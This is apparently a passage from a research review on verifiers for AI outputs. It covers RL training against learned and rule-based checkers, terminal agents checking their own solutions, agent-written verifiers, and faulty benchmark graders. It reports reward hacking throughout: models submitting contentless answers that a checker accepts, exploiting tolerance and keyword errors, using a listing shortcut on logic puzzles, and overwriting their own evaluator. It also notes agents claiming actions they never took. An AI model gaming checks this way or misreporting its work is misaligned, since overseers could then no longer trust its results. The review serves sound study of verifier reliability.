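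They do show that current models can judge work well enough to be useful when no sound checker exists. VeriHarness's choices beat a single attempt with both models on all five benchmarks, even though each model was judging its own work. But the model-based verifiers missed most of the possible improvement. VeriHarness captured 28% of it with Gemini and 30% with Opus, while the expected-score method captured a similar 25% on SWE-bench Verified and 38% on Terminal-Bench. A sound and complete checker would capture all of it, because it would identify any correct attempt in the pool. This supports the advice to use such a checker where one exists, but none exists for tasks like writing a consulting report.

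The evidence on repair is more limited. Revision added 1.8 points to VeriHarness's score with Gemini and 2.4 with Opus, but the verifier had first compared ten attempts and used their disagreements to choose what to investigate. An agent that makes only one attempt has no such disagreements to use. Revision tests with AgentV-RL, the tool-using checker described earlier, started from single solutions but had mixed results. Agents that work in a terminal often check and repair their own work as they go, and studies of agents at work examine this more directly.

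A fair test of repair would give a current model one attempt and its own critique, then compare the result with the same number of fresh attempts judged by the same verifier. Without that comparison, an agent is safer keeping its original answer unless a check produces specific evidence of a fault, such as a failed test or a source file that contradicts a figure.

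## Experiments that train a model against a verifier

A verifier's verdicts can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. To study verifiers this way, researchers train the same model several times, changing only the verifier each time, and test the resulting models on new problems.

Training tests a verifier harder than an audit does because the candidates change in response to the verdicts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the refund. Two are correct, and the verifier accepts both, along with one wrong attempt. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. GRPO, the training method described earlier, subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, here 0.48. Each accepted attempt gets a score of +1.29 and each rejected one −0.77. The wrong attempt gets the same boost as the correct ones, which makes similar attempts more likely. An error that affects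 one in a thousand candidates in an audit can become common during training if the model can learn to cause it.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how the average reward can rise while performance on the intended task declines, the usual sign of reward hacking. Because the reward alone does not show this decline, researchers have a more trusted judge grade some of the attempts and then compare the judge's scores with the reward.

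### Learned checkers as the source of reward

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with reference answers. In one run, Math-Verify alone set the reward. In the others, a language model also judged the answers that Math-Verify rejected, so no run tested a learned checker alone.

One of these language models was R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a small reasoning model that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of correct judgments. In their audit, it had higher precision and recall than the same model before fine-tuning. GPT-4o, as the independent judge, regularly graded the answers that the model being trained gave to 1,000 training problems.

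For about 450 steps, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's scores. Then the reward jumped. GPT-4o's scores later fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the fine-tuned checker accepted. This did not happen with the same checker before fine-tuning, although that version had done worse in the audit.

The table shows results for three training sets. The two mathematics columns give the average percentage correct on six benchmarks, and the science column gives the percentage correct on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA.

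| Source of reward | Mathematics (DeepScaleR) | Mathematics (Skywork-OR1) | General science (WebInstruct-Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With the untrained checker | 57.3 | – | – |
| With R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| With general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint (saved version) of each run, so they don't reflect the final collapse. Even so, adding the fine-tuned checker gave worse results than Math-Verify alone on Skywork-OR1. On the science questions, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's scores after only about 200 steps, and the model ended slightly below its starting point.

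Huang and colleagues also trained a model with xVerify-3B, a discriminative checker. At each of seven checkpoints up to step 550, the reward was within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 21.7% on the AIME24 competition problems at the last checkpoint, compared with 20.4% for the best of the other DeepScaleR runs.

They suggest two reasons for the difference. First, a misleading answer can influence the reasoning that a generative checker writes before its verdict, whereas a discriminative checker writes no reasoning. Second, training a checker only to separate correct from incorrect answers may teach it to ignore irrelevant features of the text, while a generative checker learns to produce whole explanations and so may pick up more accidental associations between style and correctness.

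Their tests with deliberately bad answers suggest that the verifiers differ in robustness. On average across 13 kinds of bad answer, xVerify-3B accepted 0.4%, general-verifier 7.7%, the untrained checker 12.3% and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B 18.8%. Size does not explain xVerify's advantage, because its version with 0.5 billion parameters accepted only 0.1%. But xVerify was also trained on different data, so the experiment does not show whether either of the two proposed reasons is right.

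General-verifier and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B both reason before giving a verdict, but Huang and colleagues report reward hacking only with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. A verifier's weakness therefore does harm only if the model being trained learns to exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model they trained was too weak to exploit the untrained checker, in which case a stronger model might succeed.

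Step checkers can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which a small model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% when a step checker supplied the reward.

### Random errors and the predictions from J

A real checker makes several kinds of mistake, so it is hard to tell which kind harms training. Some researchers instead start with a checker they trust and add errors of a known kind.

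Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B against unit tests for about 10,000 Python problems and reversed some of the tests' verdicts at random. They repeated the training five times for each pair of error rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems. In their theory, whether accuracy rises or falls depends on the sign of J, which is the share of correct attempts accepted minus the share of wrong attempts accepted.

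| Wrong attempts accepted | Correct attempts rejected | J | New problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory, even for a verifier that rejects 70% of correct programs. The theory also predicts that random errors only slow learning, so a model with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. The runs lasted 1,410 steps, too few to test whether the models would all end at the same level.

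Of the two verifiers with J = 0.3, the one that rejected correct work gave a better result than the one that accepted wrong work. Rad and colleagues' formula for the speed of learning, which divides J by the standard deviation of the rewards, may explain the difference. At the starting accuracy, the standard deviation is 0.19 for the first verifier and 0.44 for the second. The first should therefore give a stronger signal early in training, although the formula assumes far more attempts per problem than the eight used here.

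J is a less reliable guide across different models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was 0.4.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

A model can't learn to exploit random verifier errors, because no change in its answers makes them more likely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the response. They used sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so that a program could always determine the right answer. They made the verifier err in different ways and trained two models for 500 steps with each version. The table gives the percentage of new problems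 that the models solved on a single attempt.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with a word that tends to accompany sound working | 64.3 | 54.3 |
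| Accepts any response with a word that tends to accompany a bad method | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the two models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the problems. Random verifier errors did little harm to Qwen, but a verifier that rejected half of the correct answers lowered OLMo's final score by 13.5 points. Egashira and colleagues describe the usual effect of random errors as a delay in learning, but the final scores do not show whether OLMo would have caught up with more training.

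The systematic false acceptances did far more damage. When the verifier accepted answers within 10% of the right one, the models quickly learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost all attempts then earned the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from and stalled.

Mathematical checkers normally use tolerances much smaller than 10%, but these can also cause problems. In a further test, an instruction-tuned Qwen model that was already good at giving nearly correct answers stopped improving at a relative tolerance of 0.0001, the setting in one of the rule-based checkers that Xin audited. The model's accuracy eventually fell at every looser tolerance tested.

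The last two rows of the table show that equally simple errors can have very different effects. In one case, the models added the rewarded word to mostly correct working. In the other, they adopted the method associated with the word, writing code they could not run and making up its output.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. They score each attempt as GRPO would if the verifier made no mistakes, then average these scores over the attempts that have the rewarded feature:

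C = (1/n) Σ A*, summed over the n attempts with the feature

A* is the error-free score of an attempt. Suppose half of a large group of attempts are correct, so a correct attempt scores +1 and a wrong one −1. C is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 if 80% of the attempts with the feature are correct, and −0.6 if 20% are.

They tested this measure in 51 further runs, each of which rewarded a different three-word phrase:

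- **Positive C:** the phrase spread, and accuracy levelled off below its normal value. This could happen even if the phrase was rare at first, because it spread along with correct working.
- **Negative C, common phrase:** accuracy collapsed, because the reward reinforced a bad method.
- **Negative C, rare phrase:** the phrase became rarer still and did little harm.

Training against the same verifier can make one model collapse but not another. The instruction-tuned Qwen model learned normally because it never produced the word that had caused the other models to collapse.

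An error rate measured before training cannot capture these effects. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the verifier accepted, so that it accepted only those that were too high or only those that were too low. This reduced the initial false acceptance rate but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. They suspect the one-sided error pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

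Systematic false rejections usually did less harm. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers whose language the detector misidentified. Both then improved at arithmetic. However, if the verifier rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, the model cannot avoid the rejections and learns nothing from those questions.

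Using a perfect verifier at every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step. The models still usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct working.

### A logic checker that tested too little

Symbolic checkers can also reward the wrong behaviour if their specification leaves out part of the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a general rule that separates them, such as "trains with a red car go east". A program runs the model's answer and checks whether it gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle.

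A model can pass this check by listing the trains that go east, without giving a general rule that explains why they do. Helff and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter check that renames the trains and runs the same answer again, so that a general rule still works but a list of the old names fails.

Two copies of Olmo-3-7B trained for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the original checker and the other by a stricter one. With the original checker, the reward and the score on the stricter check rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, the gap stayed close to zero. Each version was run only once, but the two runs differed only in the checker, and the gap was large.

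The shortcut also appeared in finished models. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, used it on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while the larger GPT-5 used it on only 4 of all 1,000 puzzles. Helff and colleagues found no cases among models they believed had not been trained this way, although they had to infer how OpenAI trained its models. A comparison between two open models is easier to interpret. OLMo-3 32B never used the shortcut, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used it on 13 of 1,000 puzzles.

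### Weak unit tests that did little harm

A verifier can also accept wrong solutions throughout training without much effect on the model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares two sets of unit tests for the same 250 Python tasks, an original set with about three tests per task and an extended set with about 105. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B five times with each set, for 400 steps, and scored the resulting models with extended tests on new tasks.

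Training with the original tests produced rewards 8.37 percentage points higher, but the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The upper limit of the estimated loss was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin the study set in advance. However, the models gained only about two points from training, so a loss of about a third of that gain remains possible.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests did not grow over the 400 steps, and Gupta and Joshi report the same for 800 steps. The errors seem to have come from mistakes the models already made before training. Untrained models produced the same kinds of wrong output, and on the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different.

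These results fit with those of Egashira and colleagues. In the train puzzles, one shortcut worked on every task, so each success made the model more likely to use it on the next. The weak unit tests accepted different mistakes on different tasks, so the model had no single shortcut to learn. The short training and small models may also have contributed, and a more capable model might find a general way to pass weak tests.

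An audit before training predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs. The audit sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. During training, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests on tasks the audit had flagged, compared with 2.1% on the others. A developer could use such an audit to decide which test suites to repair first.

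### The case for simple rules

DeepSeek popularised this kind of training in 2025 with its reasoning model R1, which used rule-based rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, DeepSeek chose rules because they are hard to hack. The experiments above mostly support that choice for mathematics problems with short, definite answers. Rules that compare answers with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct work. These errors withhold rewards but do not reward wrong work, and the model can often avoid them by changing the format of its answers.

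The argument is weaker for rules that test only a sign of success, as the logic checker does. Gupta and Joshi add that replacing rules with a learned judge is dangerous only if the model can learn to make the judge accept wrong outputs.

Rules also withhold rewards that would have helped the model learn. Huang and colleagues' audit found that rules reject a modest share of correct mathematical answers and about half of correct science answers. The model trained with Math-Verify alone scored 2.3 points below the best alternative on DeepScaleR and 3.6 points below it on the science questions.

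However, a more accurate checker does not always improve the trained model much. Gupta and Joshi note that xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify at judging fixed answers, but improved the trained model's score by only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward. Huang and colleagues recommend rules wherever they have both high precision and high recall. Where a learned checker is necessary, they recommend a discriminative one over a generative one.

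### Mostly Qwen, mostly mathematics

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 46 training studies, 44 of which used a Qwen model. Most of the studies used mathematics problems, and few trained models with more than 32 billion parameters.

The reliance on Qwen matters because these models can improve even when the reward contains no information. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them from memory, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. A higher MATH-500 score for this model is therefore weak evidence that a verifier works. The arithmetic experiments avoid this problem because they used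 new sums generated by a program, and their results were similar for Qwen and OLMo.

Gupta and Joshi found no study up to September 2026 that trained agents against verifiers, such as one that trains an agent to issue refunds and compares ways of checking them. Results from mathematics may not carry over, because an agent can sometimes change the files or programs that determine its reward. The closest evidence comes from coding experiments in which the model could overwrite its own evaluator. In one, Phi-4-mini ended up cheating on 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. In another, only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

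## Studies of agents at work: the checks they write and the checks that grade them

In an audit, researchers choose the verifier and give it a finished candidate. An agent at work has to decide when a solution is ready to check, what evidence to look for and how to respond to a bad result. It can fail at any of these steps, even if it would judge a fixed set of candidates well. Several studies from 2026 observe these decisions directly, but they rely on benchmark graders to establish which work was correct, and those graders also have faults.

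### How terminal agents check their own solutions

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten command-line agents. Each agent attempted the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1 three times. Three language models read the record of each run and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution it could have submitted. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official grader, so they could compare the result of the agent's own checks with whether the solution was correct at that point.

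In one run, the agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. It filled in the missing steps, compiled the file and got an error. It then rewrote the faulty step, recompiled the file without errors and stopped. The official grader rejected the first version and accepted the second, so the agent had found and fixed a real error.

The agents checked 99.5% of their first complete solutions, although their basic instructions did not ask them to. These checks detected only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and the agents fixed 49.4% of the errors they detected. Solutions that passed the agents' own checks were correct 51.5% of the time. The table covers four of the ten agents and the average of all ten.

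| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Correct solutions passed | Passed solutions that were correct | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 92.6 | 29.8 | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 93.1 | 62.8 | 75.7 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 89.8 | 67.3 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 91.5 | 64.2 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
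| Average of ten | 31.9 | 61.4 | 90.3 | 51.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 |

### Why a pass meant so little

About 90% of correct solutions passed, yet a solution that passed was about as likely to be wrong as right. Bayes' rule, which gives the same formula as the retry loop, explains how both can be true:

P(correct, given a pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

On average, 31.9% of first solutions were correct (p), 90.3% of the correct ones passed (a), and about 38.6% of the wrong ones also passed (f). Out of 1,000 first solutions, 319 would be correct, and 288 of those would pass. Of the 681 wrong ones, 263 would also pass. So 288 of the 551 passing solutions, or 52%, would be correct. The measured figure is 51.5%, and the small difference arises mainly because the inputs are averages over ten agents.

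The checks were informative, since solutions that passed them had a 52% chance of being correct, up from 32% before checking. But the starting rate was low. If 80% of first solutions had been correct, 90% of those that passed the same checks would have been correct. To reach 90% from the actual starting rate, the agents would have had to detect about 95% of wrong solutions.

A failed check was strong evidence that a solution was wrong. Solutions that failed a check were wrong 92.7% of the time, because most solutions were wrong to begin with and few correct ones failed.

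Qwen3.5-9B detected a larger share of its own errors than GPT-5.5 did, yet the solutions it passed were less than half as likely to be correct. Its first solutions were so often wrong that even the small share of errors it missed outnumbered its correct solutions. The four agents with the best first solutions all detected less than 60% of their errors, while the other six detected more. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that wrong solutions from stronger models are harder to recognise.

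Many of the checks may also have been narrow. Luo and colleagues counted a round of checks as a pass if at least one gave the expected result and none exposed an error, so confirming that an output file existed was enough. The 51.5% therefore measures the checks agents chose to run, and more thorough checks might do much better.

### What the agents gained from checking

Despite these weaknesses, the agents' success rate rose from 31.9% for first solutions to 57.3% at the end of the run. Based on the figures for each model, repairs of errors found in the first round of checks account for roughly 19 of these 25 points. Repairs of errors found later probably account for much of the rest.

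This result is far better than that of GPT-4's self-critique, and a likely reason is the source of the feedback. GPT-4's feedback was only its own assessment of a colouring, whereas a terminal agent can run a compiler or a program and read the output. The study has no control group that used the same effort for fresh attempts, so it does not show that repair is the best use of effort.

Repair success and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 across the ten agents. This does not prove that better repair causes better results, because a model that is good at solving tasks will usually do well on both measures.

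Some of the gain could also come from how the study defines a first solution. On 20 hand-checked runs, the three labelling models gave fully correct labels 77% to 87% of the time, and all three agreed on the exact starting point in only 74% of runs. If they marked that point too early, unfinished work would count as a wrong solution and ordinary development as a repair.

Luo and colleagues then tried to teach better checking to three smaller Qwen3.5 models. Each smaller model worked until it had a complete solution, and then a stronger model, GLM-5.2, took over to check and repair it. They kept the successful runs and trained the smaller model only on GLM-5.2's part. This raised success rates on TerminalBench2.1 by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points, compared with 1.1 to 8.6 points from training on complete runs by GLM-5.2 with the same tasks and number of examples.

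The difference was larger on SWE-bench Verified, which was not used in training. Training on complete runs lowered success rates there by 6.4 to 25.9 points, while the new method's effect ranged from −2.2 to +4.3 points. Luo and colleagues argue that a model needs practice on its own mistakes, which differ from those of a stronger model. First solutions also became more accurate, by 5.5 points on average, while the gain made after the first solution grew by 7.2 points, so the improvement did not come from checking alone.

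### Agents that write a verifier for others

An agent can also write a verifier as a separate program, for instance to filter training data. This is harder than checking one solution, because the program has to accept every valid way of doing the task. *VerifierBench*, by Yin and colleagues, tests this ability on 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks, and the tasks cover tool calls, changes to a system's state, and software repairs.

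The agent receives the same instruction and environment a solver would. It writes one program that returns pass or fail, and may test it on its own examples. The researchers then run the program on hidden cases, 4,993 in total. The 1,566 valid cases include reference solutions, the same solutions in a different form, and solutions that use a different approach. The 3,427 invalid cases include unfinished work, near misses and deliberate attempts to fool the verifier.

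Yin and colleagues tested 19 models in the same harness, the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools. All 19 were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Each model's score is the sum of these two percentages minus 100, which is in effect J from the earlier sections, as a percentage. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
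|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

The verifiers accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. On average, they accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on tool-call tasks, but only 40.2% on software repairs and 27.7% on tasks that change a system's state. A tool call has few correct forms, while an agent can reach the same database state in many ways.

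The harness also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which was the highest score. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 when run in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Prompts, tools and reasoning settings all changed together in these comparisons, so their effects can't be separated.

### Verifiers that reject everything

Verifiers that rejected every case of their task, valid or not, produced 88% to 96% of all false rejections in the records of nine models. Yin and colleagues call these all-reject verifiers.

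The banking task described earlier shows how such a verifier arises. The agent under test had to submit a customer's card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. GPT-6-astra wrote the verifier and included a list of permitted tools to catch unrelated changes to the bank's data. The list omitted a query that only looks up a customer's past disputes, so the verifier treated the query as an unsupported change and rejected every valid run without replaying any of them.

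GPT-6-astra's own tests could not have exposed the mistake, because its example of a correct run left out the same query. That example also failed, because the agent had used up its limit of 20 executions and the verifier could no longer replay the run. The agent submitted the verifier even though it acknowledged that it had not confirmed that any correct run would pass.

Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers. In eight cases, the agent that wrote the verifier had never seen it accept a complete solution. In the other eight, the agent had, but only with examples that shared the verifier's mistaken assumption. One verifier for a software repair rejected valid edits to one type of file, and the agent had tested it only with an edit to another file. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the error. The researchers chose these 16 cases to explain known failures, so the even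 split does not show how common each cause is.

An average acceptance rate of about 65% can mislead. In a separate set of GPT-6-astra's verifiers, about a third rejected everything, so the other two thirds must have accepted more than 90% of valid solutions. A developer with one known correct solution for each task could find and discard the verifiers that reject everything. An agent at work usually has no solution it knows to be correct, since its own attempt might be wrong.

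A verifier that rejects every solution also looks secure, because it accepts no attacks. On tasks that change a system's state, GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers accepted none of the deliberate attacks but only 23.0% of valid solutions. If a verifier rejects everything, an agent in a retry loop never finishes, and a model in training learns nothing from that task.

Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort from low to high did not solve the problem, as its score changed by +0.5 in one harness and −1.3 in another. On the 127 tasks that allowed executions, the number of runs that used up their executions rose from 4 to 77 in the first harness, often leaving none to test the finished verifier.

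### Three aids for writing verifiers

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried to prevent such mistakes by changing the harness. Their system adds three things to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent:

- **An evidence header** lists exactly what the verifier will be able to read, such as the conversation and the database before and after the run. The agent must declare a requirement unchecked if none of this evidence can settle it.
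- **A library of domain rules** supplies obligations that the task description leaves out. It has 19,603 entries on finance, law, airlines and banking, and the agent looks up those that apply.
- **Nine authoring principles** cover common programming mistakes. For example, a verifier should judge results instead of methods, and must reject a run that does nothing.

In an airline task that illustrates the library, a customer wanted to use her full free baggage allowance. Plain Claude Code wrote a verifier that allowed no free bags on the cheapest fare, so it rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With the additions, Claude Code found a rule that ties the allowance to membership status, and its new verifier accepted the booking.

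The researchers used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, to measure how well the verifiers agreed with the official graders. They counted a missing verdict as a mistake. Every harness used the same model, GLM-5.2. "Plain" means without the three additions.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Plain OpenCode | Best of seven plain harnesses | Worst of seven plain harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
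| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| TB-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but by only 0.03 to 0.08 over the best plain harness. Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration once, and two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.08, so these leads could be partly luck. The 0.22 improvement over plain OpenCode on τ²-bench is much harder to attribute to chance. But with GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's own harness did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

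The authoring principles mattered most on τ²-bench. Without them, agreement fell to 0.25, well below plain OpenCode's, because the agent used the extra information to write more checks and rejected more correct runs. Removing the library lowered agreement to 0.47. The library's airline and banking entries came from τ²-bench's policy documents and tasks outside the test, so a developer without such material would probably benefit less.

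On Terminal-Bench, missing verdicts did as much harm as wrong ones. The pi harness had the highest agreement, 0.67, on candidates that received a verdict, but it gave no verdict for 67 of the 189, which reduced its overall score to 0.05. Veritas left only 7 without a verdict but accepted just 45% of the reference solutions, so it was also usually too strict.

### Why Veritas trusts the state over the transcript

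The evidence header also gives precedence to a comparison of the environment before and after the run. If that comparison can settle a requirement, nothing in the transcript can overrule it. Zhang and colleagues give it precedence because an agent can claim an action it never took, which also makes a success message weak evidence. They added this rule after some verifiers had accepted runs in which the conversation contradicted the database.

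In one banking task, the agent had to verify a customer's identity before helping her. The researchers took a correct run and removed the call that recorded the verification, along with its result. The customer still gave her date of birth and address in the conversation, and plain OpenCode's verifier accepted the altered run on that basis. The verifier from Veritas checked the verification history for a new entry, found none and rejected the run. The official grader also rejected it.

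The altered run is a little artificial, because the agent did ask the customer for her details and only the record is missing. The rule applies only to what the database stores, so the verifier also used the transcript to check that the agent had looked up the customer's transactions. In the refund example, the verifier would likewise need to check the transcript for the customer's confirmation if the shop's database does not record it.

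### Faults in the tests of SWE-bench

According to Zhang and colleagues, official graders tend to make the opposite mistake from verifiers that agents write. The history of SWE-bench shows both kinds of mistake. SWE-bench grades an agent's repair with the tests that the software's developers wrote for their own repair.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports the first large screening. Three developers from a pool of 93 reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. A serious objection from one reviewer was enough to remove a task, and OpenAI thought the filter was probably too strict, so the 61.1% is best read as the share of tasks whose tests reviewers suspected.

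One rejected task described a program that ignored a setting. The test required the exact warning text that the project's developers had agreed on in a later discussion, which the agent could not see.

The screening concentrated on tests that were too strict, and tests that were too lenient remained. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests, then compared how agents' repairs and the official repair behaved on them. Two of the researchers reviewed each difference. They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 repairs that had passed were wrong. One task required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test covered only data missing from both inputs, so a repair passed even though it failed when only one input was incomplete. The method can find a weak test only if some agent has submitted a repair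 that exposes it, so 26 is a minimum.

Yu and colleagues also found that the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs recorded some test names wrongly in 271 of the 500 tasks. In one case, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Most of these errors did not change a verdict. Together, the weak tests and the log reader had let 169 wrong repairs pass, and correcting both changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on the public leaderboard.

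Overly strict tests had also survived the screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as the function name get_annotation, which the task description did not mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and a further 5.1% had other faults.

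The audit covered only hard tasks, which are more likely to be faulty, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Even if all the other tasks were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the 500. The research organisation Epoch AI gives a lower estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch AI and OpenAI may have used different standards, but OpenAI's audit had more reviewers per task than the original screening, so its higher figure deserves more weight.

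Such tests can reward memory instead of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. The tests for one task required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation after finding faults in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

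### Faults in other official graders

Yin and colleagues removed all 37 tasks they had collected from Terminal-Bench. The program mentioned earlier, which counted skipped tests as passes, affected 35 of them. Of the other two, one had a grader that counted a browser's failure to start as a successful check, and the other had a grader that both passed and failed the same solution.

For *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues audited the official graders of six benchmarks.

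| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept wrong work or reject correct work |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept a near miss; in 24 more, the database check passes a run that does nothing |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to a reference repair with one part removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
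| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accept a corrupted output |
| TB-Science | 70 | 3 accept a corrupted output |

The rows cannot be ranked, because the researchers tested the benchmarks in different ways. MCP-Atlas is the only one of the six that relies on a model as its judge, and the only one with many unstable verdicts. The grading programs were more consistent but often checked too little. One grader in Agents' Last Exam compared five totals and gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer". As with the faulty Lean statements described earlier, the grader ran correctly but its specification left out part of the task.

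### Mistaken labels in the studies of agents

The same kinds of fault can affect the studies that rely on these graders. Of the 1,000 terminal solutions in the calculation, 263 passed the agent's own check but failed the official one. If the official grader had wrongly rejected one in ten of these, the reliability of a pass on the agent's own check would rise from 52% to 57%. If it had wrongly accepted some of the 288 that passed both checks, the reliability would fall. Luo and colleagues did not audit the grader, so the direction of any error is unknown.

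The other two studies did screen their graders. Yin and colleagues excluded 45 of 267 tasks with confirmed faults, and Zhang and colleagues kept only 89 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks. Screening makes the remaining labels more reliable but may favour tasks whose requirements are easy to check. Both studies built most of their candidates by altering reference solutions, and real attempts can fail in less obvious ways. If an official grader is still too lenient, a stricter verifier will be marked wrong when it correctly rejects an attempt the grader accepts.

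### How often current agents cheat

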